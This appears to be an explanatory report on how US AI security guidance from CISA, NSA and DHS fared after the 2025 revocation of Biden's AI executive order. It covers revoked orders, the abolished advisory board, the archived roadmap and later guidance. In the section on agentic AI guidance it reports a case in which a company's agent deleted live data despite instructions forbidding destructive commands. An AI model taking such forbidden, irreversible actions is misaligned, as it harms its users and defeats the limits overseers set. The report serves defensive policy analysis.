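# Continuity of US AI security guidance through the 2025 change of administration

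## US AI security guidance before January 2025

AI security guidance is voluntary advice from government agencies on protecting AI systems from attack and defending against attackers who use AI. A typical document describes how an AI system can fail or be attacked, then recommends countermeasures to the people who build, buy or run it. In 2023 and 2024, several US federal bodies wrote such guidance, often with allied governments. The most prominent was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the country's civilian cyber defence agency. Much of this work coincided with an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

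Some of the threats in these documents are old and others are specific to AI. CISA (2024) listed six when it announced one of the guides. Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data, input manipulation uses crafted inputs to make a trained model misbehave, and model stealing copies the model or its training data. The other three are invented answers ("hallucinations"), threats to privacy and intellectual property, and the re-identification of people in anonymized data. Most of the advice, though, is ordinary software security applied to AI. On its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, CISA compares AI with earlier generations of software whose makers left the burden of security to customers. For both, it recommends "secure by design", the principle that a product's maker should carry most of that burden.

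### The agencies

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends civilian federal networks and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, banking and communications whose failure would endanger the country. The federal government divides this infrastructure into 16 sectors and assigns each a lead department, called its "sector risk management agency". The Department of Energy, for example, has this role for energy. CISA works across all 16 sectors. It published its AI plans in a roadmap in November 2023.

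The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects military and intelligence networks, set up its AI Security Center in September 2023, a month before Biden's order (NSA, 2024). According to NSA (2024), the center's tasks include countering weaknesses in AI systems and promoting good security practice. The document is written mainly for owners of national security systems and defence contractors.

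The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and frameworks that other agencies and companies use. Its AI Risk Management Framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST also housed the AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. The Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also published documents under its own name, and staff at its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did some of the writing.

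### How joint guidance is made

Several of the best-known documents are joint guidance, which CISA calls "joint-seal" or "co-sealed" because the agencies behind it put their seals on it. Allies also commonly use the term, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024).

One agency takes up a subject and leads the drafting, bringing in partners at home and abroad and sometimes companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, led the drafting of the November 2023 guidelines. According to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, it developed them with CISA, in cooperation with industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries. The partners then decide whether to add their names. On release, signatories announce the text through their own channels.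 CISA put out an alert about the 2023 guidelines, and NSA (2023) issued them as one of its own Cybersecurity Information Sheets.

The guidance is not binding. CISA (2023) described its contents as "suggestions and mitigations" that help people make informed decisions. Companies can ignore it, and governments that sign it do not promise to enforce it. This is probably one reason 18 countries, including Chile, Nigeria and South Korea, could sign the same text.

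It can be hard to tell from outside how much each signatory did. The NCSC called the November 2023 guidelines UK-led, but in the same press release Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, described a collaboration "led by CISA and NCSC". NSA put itself first in its own headline. A US seal on a document is therefore good evidence that a US agency approved it, but much weaker evidence that the agency's staff worked on it.

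### The main documents of 2023 and 2024

Three of the main documents are joint guidance and two came from DHS:

- *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (27 November 2023, led by the NCSC with CISA) is for organizations that build AI systems, and follows a system from design through development and deployment to operation and maintenance.
- *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* (23 January 2024, led by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre) is for organizations that use AI systems, and covers the six threats described above.
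- *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (15 April 2024, led by NSA's AI Security Center) is for organizations that install and run AI systems which somebody else developed.
- *Safety and Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (29 April 2024, published by DHS, with CISA leading the work) applies NIST's four functions to AI in the 16 sectors.
- *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (14 November 2024, published by DHS and its AI advisory board) proposes duties for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government.

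CISA, NSA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) signed all three pieces of joint guidance, but the allied signatories varied. Agencies from 18 countries, including the United States, backed the first text, and agencies from 11 backed the second. For the third, CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) names partners only from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A smaller group of signatories after 2025 would therefore not, by itself, break with earlier practice.

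NSA presented its April 2024 text as the start of a series. The center planned to work with global partners on data security, content authenticity, model security, identity management, testing and red teaming (trying to break a system to find its flaws), incident response, and recovery. Because NSA drew up this list before the 2024 election, it is a useful baseline for comparing what came later.

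The two DHS documents, by contrast, address infrastructure operators and their suppliers, and they cover accidents as well as attacks. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reports that CISA's analysis for the April guidelines sorted the risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. The sector agencies had reported more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, mostly predictive systems supporting work that was already partly automated. Easterly said CISA had led the development of the guidelines "on behalf of DHS", so CISA had a larger role than the department's name on the cover suggests. The November framework came from the advisory board, which the law firm Akin Gump names as co-publisher in *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

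CISA also published some material alone. Its list of AI publications includes an essay arguing that AI, like any other software, must be secure by design, a piece on red teaming, and a playbook for companies willing to share AI-related security information with the agency. In June 2024 it ran a tabletop exercise in which government and companies practised responding to an AI security incident.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

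Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), is dated 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can revoke it without congressional approval. Executive Order 14110 covered subjects ranging from labour markets to bioweapons. The instructions most relevant to CISA are in section 4.3 of the official text, which covers critical infrastructure and cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2023).

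Biden first required the sector agencies and relevant regulators to assess, within 90 days and at least once a year after that, how the use of AI might expose their sectors to critical failures, physical attacks and cyber attacks. They had to coordinate with CISA's director on risks that cross sectors and send the results to DHS. The first assessments arrived on time, in January 2024, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, judged them incomplete. DHS was partly at fault, since its guidance, according to GAO, did not have the agencies fully measure how much harm an attack could cause or how likely one was.

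The order gave DHS 180 days to work NIST's framework and other security guidance into safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners. DHS published them on 29 April 2024, and MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that it met the deadline. The guidelines were voluntary, but the order also provided for making them binding. Within 240 days of their completion, the president's national security adviser and budget director were to coordinate work to "develop and take steps" towards making them mandatory, in whole or in part. Counted from publication, that period ended on 25 December 2024, less than four weeks before the administration changed and the order ended.

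The order also required DHS to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board of experts from companies, universities and government to advise the department and infrastructure operators on security and incident response. Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* dates the board's first meeting to May 2024.

The last of the four main tasks required DHS and the Department of Defense each to complete a pilot project within 180 days, using AI such as large language models to find and fix flaws in critical government software and networks. The Department of Defense covered national security systems, and DHS covered the rest. Each had to report to the White House within 270 days of the order on what it had found and fixed. CISA ran the DHS pilot.

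Other sections also covered AI security. Section 11 put DHS in charge of work with allies on AI risks to infrastructure and gave it 270 days to plan how to encourage other countries to adopt the new guidelines. Section 4.1 had NIST write guidelines for red teaming and generative AI companions to two of its existing frameworks, one for AI risk and one for secure software development. There was also one set of requirements for companies, in section 4.2, which directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report, among other things, how they protected their model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. CISA had no part in this requirement. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

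### What rested on the order and what on the statute

CISA did not need the order to give advice on AI. Congress created the agency in November 2018 by renaming and reorganizing an older part of DHS, and Title 6 of the U.S. Code sets out its duties. The director must coordinate with bodies outside the federal government, "including international entities", and provide analysis and technical help to infrastructure operators who ask for it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, to whom the director reports, must recommend measures to protect critical infrastructure. Under another section of the Code, the functions of CISA's cybersecurity center include giving "information and recommendations on security and resilience measures" to federal and non-federal bodies, and working with international partners to improve cybersecurity worldwide. These provisions do not mention AI, but they are broad enough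 to cover it because AI systems are software.

Under section 13, nothing in the order was to impair the authority that the law already gave to any department or agency. The order therefore added tasks and deadlines, but the agencies' existing powers did not depend on it.

This work can be sorted roughly by its legal basis. The order required the yearly sector assessments, the advisory board, and the plans to make the guidelines mandatory and to promote them abroad. The recommendations, technical help and cooperation with foreign agencies were based on statute. The three pieces of joint guidance also belong in the statutory group, because section 4.3 called for none of them and two were led by foreign agencies, which a US president cannot direct. The April 2024 guidelines are a mixed case, because DHS wrote them on Biden's order but could have published much the same advice without it. The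 same is true of the software-flaw pilot.

The law makes recommendations one of the center's functions but does not specify how many it must issue or on what subjects. It also leaves the provision of information and help to the director's "sole and unreviewable discretion", so no company or state can demand a guide to AI security. The order specified a subject and a date. Without it, CISA may still write about AI, but whether it does depends on its leaders' priorities, its staff and its budget.

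### What continuity could mean

DHS released its roles and responsibilities framework on 14 November 2024, nine days after the election of Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Reporters asked the Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, what would happen to the work. According to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*, he said only that he hoped the advisory board would persist, but he said the framework "will endure" because all 23 board members supported its practices and he expected them to carry it into their own organizations.

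Mayorkas was separating a document from the body that produced it, and the same can be done for the rest of the guidance. Continuity might mean that:

- the documents of 2023 and 2024 stay valid, so that an operator can still rely on them;
- new guidance keeps appearing as the technology changes;
- the people and the money behind the work remain;
- the same body leads it;
- allied agencies still take part.

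Guidance can continue without the same staff or lead agency. An old guide takes almost no effort to keep online, so it can stay there long after the people who wrote it have left. NSA can take up a subject that CISA drops, which continues the guidance without CISA's lead. An agency that has lost many of its specialists can also still sign a text drafted by British or Australian agencies.

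## What was revoked, archived or left in force

### Three executive orders

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). That order revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the count Trump gave in March in *Executive Order 14236* (2025). The AI order is the 59th entry on the list. The opening section justifies the revocations by citing diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation. It does not mention AI, so the order does not show what Trump objected to in Biden's AI policy, including its security parts.

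The list of revoked orders does not include Executive Order 14144 on cybersecurity, which has a section on AI. Biden signed it on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office. Trump revoked an order about AmeriCorps alumni that Biden had signed the same day, but he left the cybersecurity order unchanged until June.

When Trump revoked the 78 orders, he also told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House bodies, to review everything the government had done under them and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". Three days later, section 5 of the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required a separate review of all the policies, rules and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's AI order. Trump's science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and his national security adviser had to identify any that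 "are or may be inconsistent with" the new policy, or that stood in its way. The policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed.

The words "may be" set such a low bar that a determined reviewer could have objected to almost anything. Voluntary security advice is still hard to object to, because national security is one of the new policy's stated aims. The plan to make the April 2024 infrastructure guidelines mandatory was much more vulnerable to the review, but it had already lapsed along with the order that called for it. Trump singled out only two documents for revision, both White House budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and they had to be revised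 within 60 days. He did not tell the reviewers to publish their findings, so outsiders can only infer the outcome from what later disappeared.

On 6 June 2025, Trump amended Biden's cybersecurity order rather than revoking it. The White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) replaced the order's AI section with a shorter one, which keeps two tasks from the original text (Federal Register, 2025) and drops the rest.

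| Task in Biden's AI section, January 2025 | After June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pilot programme on AI for the cyber defence of the energy sector | Cut |
| Defense Department programme using advanced AI models for cyber defence | Cut |
| Priority funding for large labelled datasets for cyber defence research | Cut |
| Opening existing datasets to academic researchers | Kept, due 1 November 2025 |
| Priority for research on four topics, among them the design of secure AI systems | Cut |
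| Handling flaws in AI software through agencies' existing processes for vulnerabilities | Kept, due 1 November 2025 |

The largest loss was in research. Three of the four research topics concerned the security of AI itself: the safety of AI-written code, the design of secure AI systems, and recovery from incidents that involve AI. The fourth was how people and AI can work together on cyber analysis. The agencies may still fund this research, but no presidential order now requires them to prioritize it.

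Trump kept what is arguably the more practical part. It required DHS, the Department of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to track and respond to flaws and break-ins in AI software and to share the technical traces that attackers leave, all through the channels they already use for other software. Biden had given them 150 days, ending on 15 June. Trump moved the deadline to November and added the White House science policy and cyber offices to the coordination.

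The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) described the June order as a break with earlier administrations. Those administrations had tried to gather cybersecurity duties in the federal government, while Trump was passing them to industry or dropping them. In the AI section, he dropped duties but passed none to industry. CISA is not named in either version of the section, so it lost no task of its own, although DHS's work on AI flaws would naturally fall to it.

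### Why the guidance outlived the order

The revocation freed officials from the order's instructions, so the yearly sector assessments and the plan to promote the guidelines abroad were no longer required. A guide that CISA published in 2024 stays published until the agency withdraws it, because the agency had already finished it and issued it under its statutory powers. Neither of the January orders withdraws any security guide. Both also leave CISA's statutory authority unchanged, as Biden's order had, so the agency kept the same right to give advice on AI.

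Even a US withdrawal would have had limited effect on the joint guidance. CISA could have taken down its links and removed its name from future editions, but the British and Australian agencies would still have hosted the texts they had led the drafting of.

The same distinction arose in immigration law. Under Biden's order, the government had adopted certain visa and entry policies for skilled workers and entrepreneurs. AILA, the association of US immigration lawyers, wrote that it was unclear whether Executive Order 14179 would rescind them. Each policy stayed in force until someone took a further step to rescind it.

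The guidance was never binding, so infrastructure operators mainly need to know whether CISA still offers a document as current advice. It does for nearly all the guidance of 2023 and 2024, but the advisory board and the roadmap fared worse.

### The end of the AI Safety and Security Board

The Department of Homeland Security (2024) announced the board in April 2024. On inauguration day the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed every member of DHS's advisory committees. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*, his memo justified this as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and putting national security first. In a letter of 29 January that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published, a senator called the decision "brash and shortsighted" and urged the new secretary, Kristi Noem, to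 reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified people.

Mayorkas said in November 2024 that he hoped the board would persist, but Noem abolished it and seven other committees on 7 March 2025 through the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

Noem's department cited Executive Order 14217, a February order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy, as its legal ground and did not mention either of the January orders. The other committees on the list dealt with subjects such as tribal affairs, universities and data privacy, so the AI board seems to have been included in a general clear-out. Someone in the department may also have disliked the board's purpose, but nothing in the notice supports that.

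### The roadmap and its measures

CISA's own AI plan had a quieter end. CISA (2023) released the roadmap on 14 November 2023, two weeks after Biden's order and "in alignment with" it. In the document itself, CISA (2023) sorts 24 objectives into five "lines of effort":

1. Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work, above all to defend networks.
2. "Assure AI systems", which means helping governments and companies to build, buy and run AI software securely.
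3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI.
4. Work on AI with other agencies, international partners and the public.
5. Expand AI expertise in CISA's workforce.

Biden's order accounts for only part of this. CISA described the roadmap as a mix of actions the order directed and "additional actions CISA is leading". The main duties under the order that CISA listed in its FAQ did not include recruiting experts or co-signing guidance with allies. CISA also argued there that AI security was "squarely within CISA's responsibility" because of its general mission to reduce risk to infrastructure, an argument that does not depend on the order.

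The roadmap's main weakness as a plan is that CISA could hardly fail to meet it. The agency called its measurement approach "notional" and left more specific measures to its annual operating plans. None of the 24 objectives has a deadline or a target number. CISA would judge its own use of AI by "increased responsible uses" of AI tools, and its recruitment and training by "increased AI expertise", but it gave no starting level for either. For the protection of infrastructure, it proposed to count its own publications and engagements, which measures the agency's activity but gives little evidence of whether a power grid is safer.

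The oddest measure is the one for collaboration, which CISA would judge by the proportion of its AI guidance and policy documents that it developed with other US agencies and foreign partners. CISA would score 100 percent if it stopped writing its own guides and only contributed to those of others. It did admit that good measures of effectiveness were hard to find and would need refining throughout the plan.

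The roadmap's title gives the years 2023–2024, and the document has no provision for renewal, so on paper it had expired about three weeks before Trump took office. It was also tied to CISA's strategic plan for 2023–2025, whose four goals it applied to AI.

### What became of eight objectives

With measures like these, the only way to judge the roadmap is to check what CISA did about individual promises. The eight promises below cover all five lines of effort.

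| Objective | By January 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Limit bias in CISA's own use of AI | Unknown | Unknown, probably dropped |
| 2.1 Assess the risks of AI in infrastructure sectors | Done | Dropped as a yearly duty |
| 2.4 Write guidance on secure AI systems | Done | Continued |
| 2.5 Bring AI flaws into vulnerability disclosure | Partly done | Unknown |
| 2.6 Make AI part of the secure by design programme | Partly done | Unknown |
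| 3.1 Work with industry, including through JCDC.AI | Done | Partly dropped |
| 4.5 Co-seal guidance with allies | Done | Continued |
| 5.2 Recruit AI experts | Partly done | Unknown |

The joint guides of 2023 and 2024 met both guidance objectives, 2.4 and 4.5, and CISA has continued to put out guidance since. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* (2025) promoted a guide to protecting the data behind AI systems. CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents with NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is unclear whether CISA kept its promise to include AI in its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a set of basic protections that it recommends to all infrastructure operators.

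Objective 2.1 closely follows the wording of Biden's order. The first sector assessments and the April 2024 guidelines met the objective. The duty to repeat the assessments ended when the order was revoked. CISA can still ask the sector agencies for them, but the agencies no longer have to provide them.

Objective 2.5 has a stranger history. CISA promised to help get AI flaws into the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of software flaws. It also promised to put an AI flaw through coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a test. In that process, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately, so that the maker can fix it before the public learns of it. The last promise was guidance on testing and red teaming AI systems, open-source ones in particular. CISA did publish an essay on red teaming and another on open-source AI. No result of the disclosure test seems to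 be public. (The DHS pilot does not count here, because in it the AI looked for flaws in ordinary software.)

The agency plan behind this task in 2024 has lapsed, but the task probably has firmer backing now. In a June 2025 order, Trump told DHS to bring AI flaws into its existing vulnerability processes by 1 November 2025. He did not require a public report, so it is hard to tell from outside whether DHS met the deadline.

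For objective 2.6, CISA published its essay on the subject and displayed the programme on its AI page. CISA also promised in the roadmap a "research pipeline" to work out how to support the security of AI systems in future, but there is no visible trace of it from before or after January 2025.

CISA worked with industry through two channels. One was JCDC.AI, a group of AI companies, agencies and infrastructure operators in its joint cyber defence programme. CISA had planned to publish an AI incident response playbook from that group in late 2024. CISA (2025) released a playbook on 14 January 2025, six days before the change of administration. By then it had become a "collaboration playbook" about voluntary information sharing, which is narrower in scope than an incident response plan.

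The other channel was an AI working group under the information technology industry's coordinating council, which had advised CISA and commented on its AI projects since March 2023. The committees that Noem ended in March 2025 included the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025) described the advisory council as an important mechanism for government and companies to address cybersecurity together. The companies lost the setting in which they met the government, though they can presumably still meet by themselves. ExecutiveGov later reported that Trump administration officials were working on a framework for collaboration on AI security, and it raised the prospect of a successor to the advisory council.

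SecurityWeek's *CISA Names Lisa Einstein as First Chief AI Officer* reports the agency's most visible recruitment step, but Einstein had led CISA's AI work as a senior adviser since 2023, so the appointment was a promotion and added no staff. The agency then shrank by about a third. PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* describes an agency with new AI mandates and a depleted workforce, whose acting director, Nick Andersen, was trying to prioritize "ruthlessly" while hiring again. The new hires may or may not include AI specialists.

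CISA had promised in its roadmap to look for the points at which bias enters the AI tools it uses, assess the quality of training data, and give public notice of its inventory of AI uses. It put examples of those uses on its website but seems to have published nothing about bias. After January 2025, the political climate gave civil servants little reason to continue such work under the old heading. Trump's first-day order told agency heads to stop implementing diversity programmes, and his AI order called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a rather different concern from the one in the roadmap. The bias work was probably dropped, but internal work of this kind leaves few public traces in any administration.

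A similar caution applies to the whole table, because both objectives marked "continued" without qualification involve publishing documents, the kind of work outsiders can see most easily.

### How the roadmap left CISA's pages

CISA removed the roadmap from view in stages, though the dates are not certain. CISA's list of joint AI publications still named the roadmap in a copy that a search index dated 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation. The index later dated the same copy September 2025, so the January date may be wrong. The copy cannot be from before 14 January, because it includes the playbook of that date.

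A copy of CISA's main AI page stored on 22 February also presented the roadmap as the framework for all the agency's AI work. If that date is right, CISA was still promoting the roadmap a month after Trump revoked the order behind it. But the page does not mention the January playbook, so its text may be weeks older than the date stamp. This copy, too, has a second date stamp from September.

By autumn 2025 the roadmap was no longer on the list of joint publications, but the 2023 and 2024 guidance still was. CISA still hosts a copy of the roadmap marked ARCHIVE across its pages, in a folder dated April 2025. The marked file was probably uploaded that month, although the folder name is weak evidence of when CISA decided to archive it. An April 2026 copy of the roadmap's web page carries a warning that archived content may not reflect current policy.

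CISA also updated its *Partner AI Publications* page selectively. A copy from September or October 2025 links to Trump's AI order of January 2025 but still recommends the roles and responsibilities framework of November 2024, the work of a board that DHS had abolished half a year before that copy. Mayorkas predicted that the framework would endure, and to this limited extent it has. The page no longer names the roadmap, but its introduction is close to a paraphrase of the roadmap's fourth line of effort, with the same "DHS-led and interagency processes on AI-enabled software" and the same "whole-of-DHS approach".

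The April 2024 guidelines for infrastructure owners are not on that page, although the February copy of the main AI page featured them. Their absence could be significant because they were CISA's most direct product of Biden's order, but CISA may never have put them on the partner list.

All of this evidence concerns links. A page can stay up because an editor reviewed and approved it, or because the editor left and nobody has looked at it since. The agency can also drop a title from a list without withdrawing the document. If CISA had an internal AI plan, a website would not reveal it. For example, the operating plans that were supposed to contain the roadmap's real measures may fully describe what CISA achieved, but nothing in the roadmap indicates that the agency meant to publish them.

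### Expired or disowned

CISA may have archived the roadmap because it had expired or because the new administration rejected it. Several facts support the first explanation. The roadmap's title gives 2024 as its last year, and officials who wanted to erase Biden's AI security policy would probably not have left his administration's guides on the same list or kept the roadmap online with a stamp. CISA also continued the guidance and allied work that the roadmap had promised, and the White House renewed the task on AI flaws.

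The timing is the best argument that the roadmap was retired for political reasons. It expired on 31 December 2024, but CISA still listed it after 14 January and apparently into February. The stamped copy seems to date from April, about three months after the revocation, when agencies were supposed to be reviewing what they had done under Biden's order. The roadmap was an obvious candidate for that review because CISA opened it with a quotation from the order, which it called "landmark", and promised attention to civil rights and bias as well as security. Still, government websites are often slow to retire old plans, and three months is not a long delay. The roadmap was also the only item on the list with an end date in its title, so an editor who was just removing outdated documents would have picked it too.

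CISA does not appear to have published a second AI roadmap, although an expired plan normally gets a replacement. The closest thing to one is "CISA 2030", a strategy for the whole agency published in late October 2026. The strategy's three pillars are "defend, harden, prevail" (Starks, 2026, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*). Coker (2026), in *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy*, reports that CISA wants to put rapid detection and response, and the resilience of critical services, ahead of "passive defense". Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, reports that the agency, "still recovering from major workforce cuts", also promises deeper partnerships.

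The new strategy, CISA 2030, improves on the roadmap by committing CISA to a more definite yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. But CISA 2030 is the natural successor to the 2023–2025 strategic plan, to which the roadmap was tied. It does not replace the roadmap itself, which had 24 objectives for AI alone.

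Expiry is probably enough to explain the stamp, but not the almost two years that passed without a new AI plan, which the change of administration and the loss of staff more likely caused.

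## Guidance published since January 2025

CISA kept publishing AI security guidance without a new AI plan. Between the inauguration in January 2025 and early December 2026, it issued or co-signed at least five documents. They cover the data AI systems use, AI in industrial control, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), incidents in which agents break the limits set for them, and attackers who use AI.

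### Counting the documents

The table includes documents that name CISA as an author, deal mainly with AI security, and advise organizations outside the agency. This excludes the roadmap (a plan for CISA's own work), three short essays on CISA's website, the two DHS documents of 2024, and the Five Eyes statement of June 2026. CISA similarly lists publications by DHS, other agencies and foreign partners on a separate page of its website.

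| Date | Subject | Main readers | Allied signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2023 | Building secure AI systems | Developers | Yes |
| 23 January 2024 | Using AI systems safely | Organizations that use AI | Yes |
| 15 April 2024 | Running AI systems that others built | Organizations that install AI | Yes |
| 14 January 2025 | Sharing AI security information with CISA | AI companies and their customers | None named |
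| May 2025 | Protecting the data behind AI systems | Defence contractors, agencies, infrastructure operators | Yes |
| December 2025 | AI in operational technology | Infrastructure operators | Yes |
| 1 May 2026 | Adopting AI agents | Government, infrastructure operators, industry | Yes |
| 16 October 2026 | Incidents involving AI agents in training and testing | Developers of the most capable agents | No |
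| 30 November 2026 | Attackers' AI tools | Organizations defending their networks | Canada contributed |

The first four entries come from CISA's list of AI publications and the other five from the agencies' separate announcements, so the total since January 2025 is a minimum.

From January 2023 until the change of administration, CISA issued four documents in almost 25 months, or about 1.9 a year. It issued five in the 22 and a half months afterward, or about 2.7 a year. This comparison overstates CISA's later output relative to its earlier output. The first qualifying document appeared in November 2023, and from then until inauguration day CISA issued four in under 14 months, or about 3.5 a year. The last entry is also a short web alert, which takes much less work than a joint guide. Without it, the later rate falls to 2.1 a year.

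The totals depend on which documents count. If only those with allied signatories count, there are three in each period. If the roadmap, the essays and the DHS documents also count, the earlier total rises to ten, and nothing comparable stands out in the later period, though web essays are easy to overlook. The law firm Crowell & Moring uses a much narrower rule in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), which calls the May 2026 guide the third in a Five Eyes series. In the table, that guide is the sixth with allied signatories.

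The gaps between documents are probably more informative than the rates. The longest gap was the nine months from April 2024 to January 2025, entirely under the Biden administration. Since May 2025, CISA has put its name to a substantial guide every five to seven months, so there is no sign that it stopped publishing in 2025, when it lost many of its staff.

The May 2025 guide on data security, however, is weak evidence about the new administration's priorities. NSA had listed data security first among its planned subjects in April 2024, so the agencies may well have started work on the guide under Biden, and its publication shows only that nobody stopped it. The guides on agents are better evidence, because they cover a technology that organizations adopted widely only after the change of administration.

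### AI data and industrial control

The May 2025 guide, *AI Data Security*, covers how to protect data at every stage from a model's development to its daily operation. Its premise, according to *CISA unveils guide for securing data in AI systems*, is that the accuracy and integrity of an AI system's results depend on the security of its data. The guide expands on an earlier subject, since data poisoning was already among the six threats in the January 2024 guide. The 2025 guide's named readers include defence contractors and owners of national security systems, who are more NSA's usual audience than CISA's. NSA also uses the guide's format, a Cybersecurity Information Sheet.

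The December 2025 guide is closer to CISA's own work. It deals with operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as the pumps in a waterworks. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* accepts that AI can save operators money and improve their decisions, but gives two examples of what can go wrong even without an attacker. A model of an industrial process can drift over time until it no longer matches the real plant. AI can also lead to a safety process being bypassed.

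HSToday's *CISA and Partners Issue Joint Guide to Advance Secure Integration of AI* presents the guide's four principles as a way to balance the benefits of AI against its particular risks in these systems. The first is that operators should understand AI before they rely on it. Government Technology summarizes the other three. Operators should ask whether their business case justifies an AI tool and who could get access to the sensitive plant data it uses. They should set up internal bodies to keep testing the models and check the models' compliance with regulations. They should also build safety and security into each phase of an AI project, including incident response plans.

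The December 2025 guide is only a partial successor to the DHS guidelines of April 2024, which were for the same readers but covered much more. But CISA's name is on it, several allied governments back it, and its advice is specific enough for an engineer at a power plant to use.

### Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services

CISA and its partners released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, it was the first Five Eyes guidance specifically about AI agents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, one of the partners, published the same text on its website as *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). The guide describes an agentic system as a large language model connected to tools, outside data, memory and planning software, which let it act as well as produce text. The system can pursue a loosely specified goal, make long-term plans and, in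 some cases, start other agents to handle parts of the job.

The agencies divide the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks concern what an agent has permission to do. Agents can collect more permissions over time than their tasks require, and an attacker who takes over such an agent gets all of them.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way an organization builds the system and sets it up.
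- Behavioural risks arise when an agent acts against its owner's intentions. Even an agent that works as designed may take a step that its permissions allow but that is unsafe.
- Structural risks come from the way agents, tools and data sources are connected.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct what an agent did or why, for example because the logs are incomplete.

In an alert of 19 May 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring illustrates the behavioural risks with a case that a technology company's founder had made public a few weeks earlier. The company's agent deleted live data while trying to fix a problem for a user, although its standing instructions prohibited guessing and running destructive commands. The case shows why the agencies do not rely on instructions. If the agent had lacked permission to delete that data, its misjudgement would have done little harm.

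The agencies mainly advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest that organizations consider reducing or dropping low-value repetitive work before automating it, because that may be less risky. Crowell & Moring describes the advice slightly more permissively, as a recommendation to begin with low-risk tasks and proceed in steps. The agencies want organizations to plan for unexpected behaviour and to prioritize containment and reversibility over efficiency until security standards mature.

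The detailed recommendations cover design, development, deployment and operation. Designers should give each agent the minimum access, require human approval for high-risk actions, and keep a register of authorized agents to compare with those running. Developers should train agents in simulated environments and keep evaluating their capabilities. At deployment, organizations should introduce agents in phases and isolate the riskier ones. Operators should monitor agents, keep a person involved where errors would have serious consequences, and regularly assess how likely an agent is to get around its safeguards. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices* notes that the guide focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory, which makes the register more useful than it would be for a single chatbot.

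Companies seem unlikely to confine agents to low-risk work. Crowell & Moring cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years, although only 13 percent of organizations think they have adequate governance for them. The agencies' caution is reasonable for a power company or a defence ministry, both among the guidance's intended readers. An ordinary business that already uses agents to write its software will probably get more practical value from the detailed controls than from the headline advice.

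### Incidents involving AI agents

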